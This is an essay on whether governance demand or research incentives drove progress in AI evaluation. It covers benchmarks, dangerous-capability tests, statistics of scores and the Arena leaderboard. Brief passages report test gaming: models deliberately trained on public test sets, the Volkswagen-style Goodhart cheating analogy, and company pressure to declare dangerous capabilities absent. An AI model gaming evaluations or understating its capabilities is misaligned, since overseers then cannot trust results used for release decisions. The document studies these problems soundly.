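# What drove advances in AI evaluation methods: governance demand or research incentives?

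## The two explanations and how to test them

An AI evaluation is a procedure for measuring what an AI system can do or tends to do. In the simplest evaluations, a tester gives a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law, history and chemistry, and reports the percentage it answers correctly. A test is called a benchmark when its questions and scoring rule stay fixed so that people can compare systems. One well-known benchmark is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that academics published in 2020.

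Most published work on evaluation is of this kind. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 125 papers by aim and method. They put 57% in the benchmarking tradition and about 10% in what they call the "evals" tradition, which deals mainly with safety. They picked the papers for variety, so the shares are rough. Benchmarkers usually report an average so that they can compare systems, while people who run evals tend to look for the worst case to find out whether a system is safe.

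A dangerous capability evaluation, which belongs to the evals tradition, tests whether a model could do, or help someone do, something that causes severe harm. Biological weapons are the standard example. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) is a primer by Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the company safety commitments it describes. It starts from an ideal experiment in which determined people without expertise would try to make a weapon with basic equipment and an AI model, and would be compared with a group that has no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers can instead set laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in, have a human expert play the part of a future AI adviser and turn the transcripts into automated questions, or simply quiz the model on biology and chemistry. The quiz was the most common approach when Karnofsky wrote.

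The quiz may look exactly like a benchmark, but people want to draw a different conclusion from it. A benchmark score ranks models, and a slightly wrong ranking has few consequences. A dangerous capability result has to support a claim about what particular people could do with the model, and then a decision about whether to release it. A low score on an easy quiz is decent evidence that the model is no substitute for an expert, but a high score doesn't settle whether it is one. Burden and colleagues also point out that a failure to find dangerous behaviour doesn't establish that the behaviour is absent.

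### The defenders' argument

Defenders of these tests mostly agree that the tests are weak. *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024), from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for safety risks, starts from that weakness. It cites a study in which small changes to the formatting of a prompt moved the accuracy of open models by as much as 76 percentage points. It also cites a finding by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that writing the answer options as [A] instead of (A) could shift a score by about five points. Google's Gemini Ultra beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on the MMLU exam under one method of prompting and lost to it under another.

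The effect of prompts on scores matters more for safety than for rankings, because a safety tester usually wants an upper bound on what a model can do. If a better prompt can always raise the score, a reassuring result may only mean that nobody has found that prompt yet. Apollo reduces the problem to whether testers are measuring the right quantity and how far anyone can trust the result.

So the defence is a claim about where the tests are heading. It has four steps:

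1. Decisions create stakes. Once a company or a government ties the release of a model to a test, a wrong result costs somebody something.
2. Stakes expose weak tests. People with something to lose go looking for faults.
3. Exposure brings money and effort.
4. With money and effort, the tests improve.

Apollo Research gives a concrete example of the early steps. A company that loses a great deal of money because of a test result may challenge the decision in court, where a sloppy method won't hold up. Apollo compares the field with aviation, which went from pioneers trying to stay in the air, to informal norms between about 1920 and 1950, to detailed rules based on statistics after about 1960. By Apollo's dates, the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 came in the middle period, long before the methods were mature. That supports the defenders' case, though Apollo also holds that a field becomes "ready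 for law" only at the end.

Karnofsky (2024) makes the argument most fully in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He models risk management on software companies that release a rough product, watch it fail and fix it. He argues that research alone might take decades to produce mature risk management, and that waiting for the science to settle could keep it from maturing. Using imperfect practices may be the fastest way to gather the data that rigorous research needs. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.) His Carnegie Endowment primer adds a point missing from the four steps. A commitment gives test designers a specific goal, which is to find out whether a given model is close to a particular danger. Governance demand could therefore change the kind of test people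 build even if it brought in no extra money.

Other industries offer precedents. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how deaths on American roads rose with the number of cars until campaigners won a federal safety act in 1966, which led to a national testing agency. Testers also changed what they measured over the decades, as attention moved from bad drivers to the "crashworthiness" of the car. In Europe that idea later grew to cover pedestrians and cyclists.

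Each of these steps can fail. High stakes can lead people to game a test as easily as they can expose its flaws. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, applies Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. It gives the example of Volkswagen engineers who wrote software to detect an emissions test and reduce emissions while the test ran. Volkswagen faced enormous stakes under binding law, and it responded first by cheating.

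Karnofsky himself, who worked on Anthropic's safety policy, has reported a milder form of the problem. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes enormous pressure to declare that models lacked certain dangerous capabilities, because the opposite finding would have obliged the company to pause. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls, but he wanted the pressure gone. After two and a half years of the same policy, Anthropic (2026) concluded that it had led to stronger safeguards, but that the science of evaluation still could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. A defender can answer that two and a half years is not long, but the four steps do not quite predict a forcing function that works for safeguards and leaves measurement unsettled.

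Even when the steps do work, governance may not deserve the credit. The University of Oxford's *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* describes a public research challenge in which entrants found loopholes in a safety metric and raised their scores without building anything safer. The organisers redesigned the metric for the following year. A competition that people wanted to win was therefore enough to produce roughly the whole of the defenders' loop.

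### The rival explanation

The rival explanation is that most progress in evaluation came from people pursuing goals other than governance. Some were responding to research incentives: publication, citation, curiosity and the wish to speed up capability research. Others were responding to commercial demand, the need of AI companies and their customers to build, compare, market and buy products. On this account, companies writing safety policies and officials drafting rules adopted methods that others had already developed.

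Apollo Research concedes much of this. It says that academics produced most of the benchmarks that drove machine learning forward, and that fairness and bias researchers had years of experience with testing and auditing before dangerous capabilities became a topic. When the essay came out, the newsletter *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024) applauded its call for a science and then raised the issue of "reinventing the wheel". The research has continued, and *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes new ways to estimate how reliable human and machine judges of AI output are and to quantify the uncertainty in rankings based on their preferences. Both safety regulators and leaderboard publishers would want these methods.

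Each explanation may be right about different tests. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht distinguishes safety evaluations from assurance services. Safety evaluations need policy support, both through rules or standards that use the results and through grants or state contracts that fund the testers. Assurance services cover a narrower range of capabilities and risks, are closer to ordinary commercial interests, and often need neither kind of support. A bank has a commercial reason to pay for a test of whether its chatbot misquotes interest rates, but nobody has the same reason to pay for a study of whether a chatbot helps amateurs make a pathogen. If Leicht is right, tests of everyday performance should improve whatever governments do, while tests for catastrophic risks should stall when policy support ends.

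Leicht is less encouraging about how policy attention affects the tests. Dramatic findings about what a model can do attract the press, and developers don't always mind, since a frightening result also advertises a powerful product. Careful work on how often a model misbehaves brings much less reward, because misbehavior in 1% of trials makes almost as good a headline as misbehavior in 50%. The attention therefore creates demand for striking results, but not for accurate ones.

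### Four kinds of governance demand

Governance demand is the need for test results that comes from binding laws, expected laws, voluntary company commitments or government testing. Each puts pressure on different people.

Binding law requires developers to test their models. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. A voluntary commitment is a company's published promise, which it can revise, to test for certain capabilities and act on what it finds. In government testing, a public body such as the UK's AI Security Institute examines models itself, so it builds tests as well as using them. Expected regulation has an effect when a company or funder prepares for a rule that no legislature has passed.

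The defenders' appeal to expected regulation, which could explain advances that came before the rules, has a solid precedent. In *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005) found that both regulation and the anticipation of it stimulated invention in scrubbers, the equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from power plant exhaust. They also found that regulation played a greater role than public spending on research. *Control of SO2 emissions from power plants*, which combines patent counts with interviews and funding data, supports the same conclusion. This is some of the best evidence for the defenders from outside AI, but it doesn't necessarily apply to AI evaluation. ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018) lists 12 conditions that influence whether environmental rules have this effect. Scrubbers are also easier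 to assess than AI evaluations, because an engineer can measure how much sulphur dioxide comes out of the chimney.

Some people have expected AI laws for many years, so any test could be explained as preparation for them. A reasonable rule is to accept expected regulation as a cause only where the builders or funders mentioned the coming rules in a record from the time, such as a grant description, a paper or a launch announcement. Apollo Research meets this standard because it wrote in January 2024 that future laws might tie risk thresholds directly to specific evaluations.

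### What counts as an advance

As models improve, top scores on a test approach 100% and it no longer separates the best systems from each other, a condition known as saturation. People then write harder questions, which is necessary but closer to upkeep than to progress in method. Issues in Science and Technology describes this as replacing the instrument, and observes that it helps only briefly before the next test saturates too. This would happen under either explanation, so it cannot help to decide between them.

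An advance in method is an improvement in at least one of four respects:

- Validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Checking whether a biology quiz predicts success at a laboratory bench would be an advance in validity.
- Precision, meaning how far the result would move if someone ran the test again or reworded the prompt. Error bars belong here.
- Realism, or how closely the tasks and conditions resemble actual use.
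- Link to a decision, so that people know in advance what they will do if the result comes out one way or the other.

The first three overlap with the criteria that Weidinger and colleagues set for a science of evaluation: instruments that give consistent readings, results that hold outside the test, and refinement over time. They use the thermometer as an example. Early thermometers gave different readings, so people looked for a more reliable liquid, and they learned something about temperature itself by calibrating the instruments. A longer scale would also have been useful, but it would not have made the readings agree.

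The line is sometimes blurry because a new set of questions can be both harder and more realistic. In that case, only the realism counts as progress. Governance demand also creates links between tests and decisions almost by definition, since any rule that refers to a test creates one. If a link alone counted as progress, the governance explanation would be confirmed even if no test had become more accurate. A link therefore counts for more when there is evidence that the test result is good enough to support the decision.

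### Demand-pull and technology-push

Economists have debated a similar question about inventions for decades. In the demand-pull theory, inventions appear where people want them and will pay for them. In the technology-push theory, advances in knowledge make inventions possible, and people find uses for them afterward.

The economist Jacob Schmookler made the classic case for demand. Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, sets out its two premises, that many people can invent and will respond to profit, and that a larger market draws more of their effort. For up to 23 industries, Schmookler compared the number of patents on each industry's equipment with how much the industry was investing. Investment accounted for 85% to 92% of the variation in patents. When he sorted a different sample of patents by the industry that had produced the invention, and measured demand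 by sales, it accounted for about 43%. His explanation was that knowledge-rich fields, such as chemistry and electronics, do more than their share of the inventing, while demand determines what they invent for.

Scherer repeated the exercise with about 15,000 patents from 443 American corporations in 245 industries and found a weaker link. Investment accounted for 54% of the variation in patents on equipment, but measures of demand accounted for only 15% to 20% of the variation in patents on industrial materials. He also noticed that invention seemed to rise and fall with demand without delay. He wrote that this might be chance, or that inventors might anticipate demand before it fully arrives. The second explanation would be consistent with researchers developing evaluation methods because they expect regulation.

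The strongest objection comes from Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*. They reviewed the studies that had named demand as the dominant influence and concluded that most defined it far too loosely. Market demand has a narrow, precise meaning in economics, but these studies used it to cover many other influences. Every useful invention meets some need, so if every need counts as demand, then demand explains every useful invention and the theory is empty. They also objected that researchers had studied how inventions spread rather than where they came from. In their view, demand is necessary but not sufficient, and supply also matters. The dispute continued, and Chidamber and Kon (1994), in *A research retrospective of innovation inception and success*, examined eight key studies and judged the evidence inconclusive.

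Both complaints apply almost unchanged to AI evaluation. A government worried about AI can find a use for almost any measurement of it, so the claim that governance needed a particular test is nearly always true in hindsight. A law that makes every developer run a test spreads that test, but may have had nothing to do with its invention.

The analogy is imperfect because the research-incentives explanation is only partly a technology-push theory, since it also includes commercial demand. Evidence that someone badly needed a better test therefore supports the governance explanation only if it is clear that the need came from governance.

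### Five questions for each case

Five questions help to pin this down for any particular method.

1. What did the builders say the test was for? Papers and announcements from the time are the best record, better than recollections. But people write for an audience. An academic who wants a safety grant will mention policy, and a company may describe a product test as a safety measure. A stated purpose is evidence of intention, and leaves open whether the test would have existed anyway.

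2. Who paid? Budgets are harder to dress up than motives, and they matter more than they used to. Weidinger and colleagues report that a single run of HELM, a broad Stanford test suite, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees and 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, where older benchmarks ran on a laptop in a few hours. The difficulty is mixed money. According to Leicht, many prominent evaluation organisations share funders with the policy groups that campaign for evaluations. Philanthropic money of this sort counts as governance demand if the funder wanted results for rules or commitments, and otherwise it doesn't.

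3. Which came first, the method or the governance use? If the method is clearly older, and nobody at the time was preparing for rules, then governance did not call it into being. The reverse order proves much less. A method that follows a law may have been on its way regardless.

4. What is the nearest equivalent that people built without any governance use in view? This is the closest thing available to a control group. If researchers or product teams reached the same technique at about the same time for their own reasons, governance was probably dispensable. If nothing similar exists, the defenders have a strong point. The comparison is never exact, though, and the supposedly independent builders may have copied.

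5. What happened when governance demand rose or fell? If work on a test speeds up after a commitment and slows down when the commitment lapses, that is good evidence of a causal link. Rises are hard to interpret, because governance demand, commercial demand and the abilities of the models have all grown together. Falls are rarer and more informative.

None of these is decisive alone, and the answers can conflict. A test might have a purely scientific stated purpose, a funder interested in policy, and a close commercial equivalent. In that case, the sensible conclusion credits both explanations. For example, research may have supplied the technique while governance demand funded the expensive version.

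The choice of cases matters as much as the questions. Mowery and Rosenberg found, among other faults, that the demand studies selected cases by outcome. The studies looked at successful innovations and asked what they had in common, but an innovation has to meet a demand to succeed. The precedents from cars and aviation have the same weakness, because they come from industries where testing ended up working. A list of good AI tests that governments now use would fit both explanations equally well. Telling the explanations apart requires cases where evaluation methods advanced without governance demand, and cases where governance demand produced no progress.

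Demand without progress is the harder of these to judge, because a defender who sets no date can always say that the improvement is still coming. Karnofsky offers a fairer standard than most critics do. He suggests judging company safety frameworks less by how rigorous they are now than by how often the companies revise them, and by whether they list the key open questions and eventually resolve them. The same standard works for a test. If people have relied on it for real decisions for several years, with funding available, at least one question about its accuracy that was open at the start should have been answered by now.

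## Academic benchmarks and the statistics of test scores

Academics inherited their benchmarking method from a government agency. But for most of the history of academic benchmarking, no law required the tests and no company had promised to act on the results. If research incentives alone can produce good evaluation methods, there should be evidence of it from that period.

### The shared-task method

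In the 1980s the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded several groups working on speech recognition and wanted to know whether they were making progress. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs had accused the field of attracting funds without reliable evidence of progress. To measure progress, DARPA required all the groups to evaluate their systems on the same test.

Researchers now call this the shared-task method. Every group trains its system on the same recordings. A neutral body, in this case the standards agency now known as NIST, holds back other recordings and scores every system on them with a single formula. For speech the formula was the word error rate, which was the number of words a system got wrong, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. A group could no longer choose a flattering test, and a system that had merely memorised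 its training recordings would do badly on the hidden ones.

DARPA's role doesn't fit neatly under either governance demand or research incentives. DARPA is a government agency, but it was checking on its own research spending, and nobody used the word error rate to decide whether a speech recogniser was safe to release. Researchers' curiosity doesn't explain the method either, because DARPA imposed it. Defenders of dangerous-capability evaluations can take some encouragement from this, since a funder with money at stake did get researchers to measure better.

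Academics later adopted the method without a funder requiring it. From 2010 to 2017, the yearly ImageNet challenge tested how well computer-vision systems sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with the test answers kept hidden. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto had an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up, and much of the field switched to neural networks. In 2018 academics and industry colleagues launched GLUE, which combined nine language tasks into one average score. Groups entered because a top ranking brought publications and attention.

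### What MMLU and HELM added

The best models beat the human score on GLUE within about a year, and its harder successor, SuperGLUE, lasted little longer. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that the tests were missing something important in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Their test, MMLU, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. Random guessing scores 25% on average. Crowd workers scored 34.5%, and the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%. The team estimated, partly by educated guess, that experts would score about 90%.

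Benchmarks before MMLU came with many practice questions resembling the test questions, so a system could succeed by learning the quirks of the dataset. MMLU gave a model at most five worked examples per subject and otherwise relied on what the model had learned from internet text. This is closer to how people prepare for exams, and it made the score better evidence of general knowledge. But MMLU also gave up a safeguard by publishing the test questions with their answers. This removed the need for a scoring server, but it also meant that nobody could keep the test out of future training data.

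The motives were mostly scientific. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to find models' blind spots, and they mention no rule or company commitment that would use the scores. They do argue that models aligned with human values will need to do well on the test's moral and legal questions. The funding was a little more mixed. The US National Science Foundation supported the work, but Hendrycks also held a student fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with a large AI safety programme. Funding a student is still very different from buying test results for a regulator.

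By 2022 the main difficulty was that developers tested their models on different datasets. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani et al., 2022) found that the original papers on two major models, Google's T5 and one of Anthropic's, had no test dataset in common. Even scores on a shared dataset might not be comparable, because they depend so much on the prompt. The project, known as HELM, ran 30 models from 12 organisations on the same tasks with the same style of prompt. This raised the share of HELM's core tasks on which the average model had results from 17.9% to 96.0%.

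HELM also measured more than accuracy. For 16 core tasks, the Stanford team tried to measure seven qualities, including fairness, toxicity and robustness to small changes such as typing errors, and covered 98 of the 112 combinations of task and quality. A Microsoft and Nvidia model was the third most accurate on a test of story comprehension, at 72.6%, but its accuracy fell to 38.9% when the testers introduced such changes. Liang and colleagues described their aim as transparency and discussed the technology's effect on society, so HELM had more of a public purpose than MMLU. But no rule required it, and it established standard testing conditions well before any binding law on general-purpose models took effect.

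### Saturation, contamination and wrong answers

MMLU is now saturated, as GLUE was before it. In 2024 researchers released MMLU-Pro, which has over 12,000 questions with ten possible answers instead of four. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), models typically score 16% to 33% lower on it, and it widened the gap between two OpenAI models from one percentage point to nine. Most of that is the upkeep any test needs as models improve, but there was also a real advance in precision, since rewording the prompt moved scores by about 2%, down from 4% or 5% on the original. By early 2026 the 15 best models all scored at least 87%, led by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 91.2%. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has since dropped MMLU-Pro and two other tests, as *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* reports.

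High scores can also come from contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) cite an audit in which GPT-4 supplied 57% of the MMLU answers that testers had blanked out, well above chance. They are promoting a rival testing platform, but others conducted the audit. Deliberate cheating is easy. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes "cheating" models built by training on the public test sets of all ten tasks in HELM's lighter version. Accidental contamination is hard to rule out because outsiders rarely know what a company trained its model on.

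Some of the official answers are wrong as well. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects. From these 5,700 questions they estimated that 6.49% of the whole test is faulty. Some questions have no correct option or more than one, some refer to a missing equation, and some have the wrong letter in the answer key. In virology, 57% of the checked questions had a fault, often because someone had copied a textbook's answers incorrectly.

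These faults can reorder a ranking. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model came 16th on the full set of virology questions but tied for first on the sound ones. The results also hint at contamination. In law and formal logic, models matched the official answers about as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, or more often. A model that works out the right answer should disagree with a wrong answer key, so Gema and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised the key.

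### Error bars

Even with a perfect answer key, test scores would still depend partly on chance. A company usually reports that its model scored, say, 82% and a rival scored 80%, with the higher number in bold. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool that the testers might have asked. A different sample would have given a different score, and the standard error estimates how much the score would typically vary from sample to sample.

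For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error of a model's score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. A model that gets 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so it runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%.

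Now suppose the rival scores 82% on a test of the same length. To find the uncertainty in the gap, Miller squares the two standard errors, adds them and takes the square root, which gives about 2.5 points. The 95% interval for the two-point lead therefore runs from roughly −3 to +7 points, so the leader may be well ahead or slightly behind. With this method, it would take about 3,000 questions to distinguish a two-point lead from chance.

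The same arithmetic applies to the top of the MMLU-Pro table. With 12,000 questions and scores near 87%, two models must differ by about 0.85 percentage points for an unpaired comparison to distinguish them. Ten of the 15 leading models score between 87.0% and 87.8%, so their order could be due to chance.

A paired comparison gives a more precise estimate from the same data. If both models answered the same questions, the tester can subtract one model's score from the other's on each question and calculate the standard error of those differences. Questions that both models got right, or both got wrong, then add almost no noise. Suppose in the 500-question example the leader alone was right on 12 questions and the rival alone on 2. The lead is still two points, but its standard error is now about 0.7 and the interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5. Because the interval excludes zero, the tester can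 conclude that the leader is better on questions of this kind. If the split were 30 to 20, the lead would still be two points, but the standard error would be 1.4, too large to establish which model is better. The method needs results for each question, which HELM provided by publishing every prompt and response.

Clustered standard errors correct the opposite mistake, claiming too much precision. A reading test called DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably miss several questions about it, so the answers are not independent. If a model always got either all or none of a passage's questions right, the test would in effect have 588 questions. The clustered formula adds a term for how strongly scores are correlated within each group of related questions. Using Anthropic's models, Miller found that it roughly tripled the standard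 error on DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. It nearly doubled the standard error on a test with the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages.

Miller works at Anthropic, so the best-known statement of these repairs came from a company rather than a university. The paper opens with the example of choosing between two models for a coding and mathematics product, and its stated audience is researchers who want to compare models. Both details suggest commercial and research motives. Governance had some role, since Miller notes that Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, already calculated the basic standard error correctly.

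Others have built on the paper. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method from two models to many. *evalci* (2026) is free software that does the calculations, and according to its documentation, "every routine it implements is decades old". Researchers had also warned in 2020 that many standard language tests were too small to detect the improvements that papers reported. So a general ignorance of statistics can't explain the delay. Practice has also been slow to change. Messing found that typical testing software still reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

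### Item response theory

A percentage score treats every question as equally informative. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams in the mid-twentieth century, drops that assumption. In a common version, the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. Researchers estimate all three from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

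When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%, and the answer gives the most information about ability. If a is 1 and a model's ability is three units above the difficulty, the model will succeed about 95% of the time. By the theory's standard measure of information, it would take five or six such questions to learn as much as from one well-matched question. This is why a saturated test can contain many questions and still measure ability poorly. It also suggests that testers can save money by using a small set of informative questions instead of the whole test.

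The theory can also help to find faulty questions. If strong models keep failing a question that weak ones pass, an expert should check the answer key. Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, applied similar statistical analysis to responses from HELM's leaderboard and passed the most suspicious questions to experts. The chart of their results shows the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be invalid. The share was highest for GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, at 42%, or 21 bad questions in a test of more than a thousand. Stanford HAI describes these shares as error rates, but they don't measure the proportion of bad questions in a whole test.

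AI models fit poorly with the theory's assumption that a single ability underlies all the answers. GPT-3 scored 35.0% on MMLU's college mathematics but only 29.9% on its elementary mathematics, which involves more calculation. A human exam board's judgment of which questions are easy may therefore be useless for predicting which ones a model will get right, and a single ability score may hide important strengths and weaknesses.

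### Whether the tests measure what they claim

These statistical methods do not show that a test has the right questions, because an exam can measure the wrong ability very precisely. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly treat benchmark results as abilities, so that a good score on mathematics problems is reported as "mathematical reasoning". Whether the score measures that ability is a question of what researchers usually call construct validity.

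*Measuring what Matters*, a systematic review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), is the largest study of the question. The review started with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and an AI model, validated against human judgments, reduced them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining papers and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed language model benchmark. For each benchmark, an expert recorded what it was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its creators concluded.

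About a fifth of the papers did not define the ability they were testing, and nearly half of the definitions in the rest were contested. Fewer than 10% of the papers used complete real-world tasks. Just over half (53.4%) gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

In 12.3% of cases, the creators also sampled carelessly, using only data that happened to be available. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model could do well on it and still fail with larger numbers. Miller's error bars treat the questions as a random sample, so they don't account for a whole class of problems being left out.

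When two experts read the same paper for the review, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It still gives the best overall picture of what research incentives had produced by 2024, which was hundreds of new tests, many published without basic checks. The review team was mostly academics on scholarships and research grants, although one of the affiliations is the UK AI Security Institute. By 2025, academic and government work on evaluation had begun to overlap.

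### Why known flaws persisted

Researchers get credit for a new benchmark or a record score, and very little for maintaining an old test. Wohnig and colleagues say that machine learning researchers treat curating and documenting data as lower-status work than building models. Branford and Kraft (2026) write in *The Benchmark Trap* that leaderboard winners receive prestige, citations and trust. They note that growing awareness of benchmarks' flaws has not made them less important, partly because nobody has a better alternative. Another drawback of correcting a test is that new scores are no longer comparable with the old ones.

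*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) offers a more general explanation from economics. It argues that a valid benchmark is a public good, meaning that many people can use it at once and its producer can't easily charge them for it. In the paper's model, a benchmark's validity is the sum of what its questions contribute. A question contributes most when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best models, and less as it leaks into training data. A benchmark therefore loses validity as models improve, and someone has to pay experts to write harder questions. The producer pays the whole cost but receives only a fraction of the benefit, because regulators, customers and rival researchers use the results for free, so it invests less than would be best for society.

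The conclusion follows from the assumptions, so the model can't show that the shortage is large. The paper's data come from micro1, a firm that supplies expert evaluators, where people doing the hardest tasks earn a premium about 28 percentage points higher than those doing the easiest. That supports the claim that good questions are expensive to write, but it doesn't show whether anyone is buying too few of them.

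The repairs to MMLU are a better test of the argument, and they count against any strong version of it. Nobody required a team led from the University of Edinburgh to recruit 14 experts and re-examine 5,700 questions that other people had written. Truong and colleagues looked for faults in nine benchmarks, and *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* examines 60 to learn which features of a test make it saturate. All of this work is free to the public. However, Esposito and Zhang predict too little investment rather than none. Universities also run largely on public and charitable money, so an academic is not quite the private producer in their model.

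The argument holds in a narrower form. Research incentives led academics to find flaws and invent remedies, but did much less to get everyone to apply them. Academics made the repairs that could become a new paper with a new name. Gema and colleagues released their corrected questions as MMLU-Redux but did not replace the original answer key, so anyone who downloaded the original test still got the faulty key. Miller's methods led to several further papers, but correct error bars remained uncommon in everyday use.

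Liang and colleagues intended HELM as a "living benchmark" that would be continually updated with new tasks and models. Stanford CRFM was still launching leaderboards in December 2025, including *HELM Arabic* (2025). Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, which took effect on June 1, 2026, the leaderboards receive no new evaluations, and volunteers look after the software when they have time. The policy mentions a lack of capacity but doesn't explain the cause, so a shortage of money is only a guess. DARPA's speech groups, by contrast, had a standards agency to hold the hidden recordings and score each round. Governments wanted AI test results far more in 2026 than when HELM began, but that interest did not keep HELM's leaderboards up to date.

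## Arena, user votes and tests built for products

Arena ranks chatbots by the votes of the people who use them. Like HELM, it began at an American university. In June 2026, when HELM's leaderboards stopped taking new models, Arena was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. AI companies and their customers pay for its more detailed results, though no law or safety commitment requires them to. Arena is therefore a fairly clean example of how commercial demand affects evaluation when governance plays no part.

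### How Arena turns votes into ratings

In spring 2023 LMSYS, a research group based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, had just released an open chatbot, Vicuna. New rivals were appearing every week, and there was no good way to compare them. A program can mark multiple-choice answers but can't easily decide which of two cover letters is better. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) announced a website where visitors decided which of two answers was better.

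On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two models, which the site chooses and labels Model A and Model B. After as much conversation as they like, the visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so nobody can favour a familiar brand. It collected 4,700 votes on nine models in its first week. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024, and found that the crowd agreed well with expert raters.

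A simple win rate would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking competitors from paired contests. Each chatbot has a rating R, and on the usual scale the probability that A beats B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A leads by 50 points, the exponent is −50/400, or −0.125, and 10^(−0.125) is about 0.75. A's probability of winning a vote is therefore 1/1.75, or about 57%. Voters would still prefer the lower-ranked model about 43% of the time, even though a 50-point gap may look decisive on a leaderboard. The higher-ranked model's expected share of votes rises to 64% with a 100-point lead and 91% with a 400-point lead.

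Arena's software finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. The formula closely resembles the one in item response theory, with an opponent's rating in place of a question's difficulty. It can predict the result between two models that have never been compared directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

Arena first rated models with Elo, the chess system, which updates ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. This suits chess players, whose skill changes, but a released model mostly stays the same. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced the switch to Bradley-Terry, which ignores the order of the votes and gave much steadier ratings. Chiang and colleagues then added a rule that sent more votes to the matchups where an extra vote would reduce uncertainty most. They also ranked one model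 below another only when the two models' confidence intervals did not overlap.

These advances made evaluation more precise, and fresh prompts from ordinary users made it more realistic. Governance had no visible part in them. The launch post discusses the difficulty of comparing chatbots and acknowledges computing donated by a university in Abu Dhabi. Academics built the method for research reasons, not in response to commercial demand, and used statistical techniques that were already 70 years old.

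Arena is weaker on validity. A vote records which answer somebody liked, and a person who asks a medical question may not know which answer is correct. The ratings are also purely relative, so they don't show whether the better answer was good enough. Voters may also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses Arena's votes on unchanged models to study voters' rising standards.

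### From student project to company

AI companies soon began using Arena to test models before release. Arena said that by April 2025 it had evaluated more than 400 models and run more than 300 pre-release evaluations. LMSYS had moved the project to its own site in September 2024 to give it "more independence".

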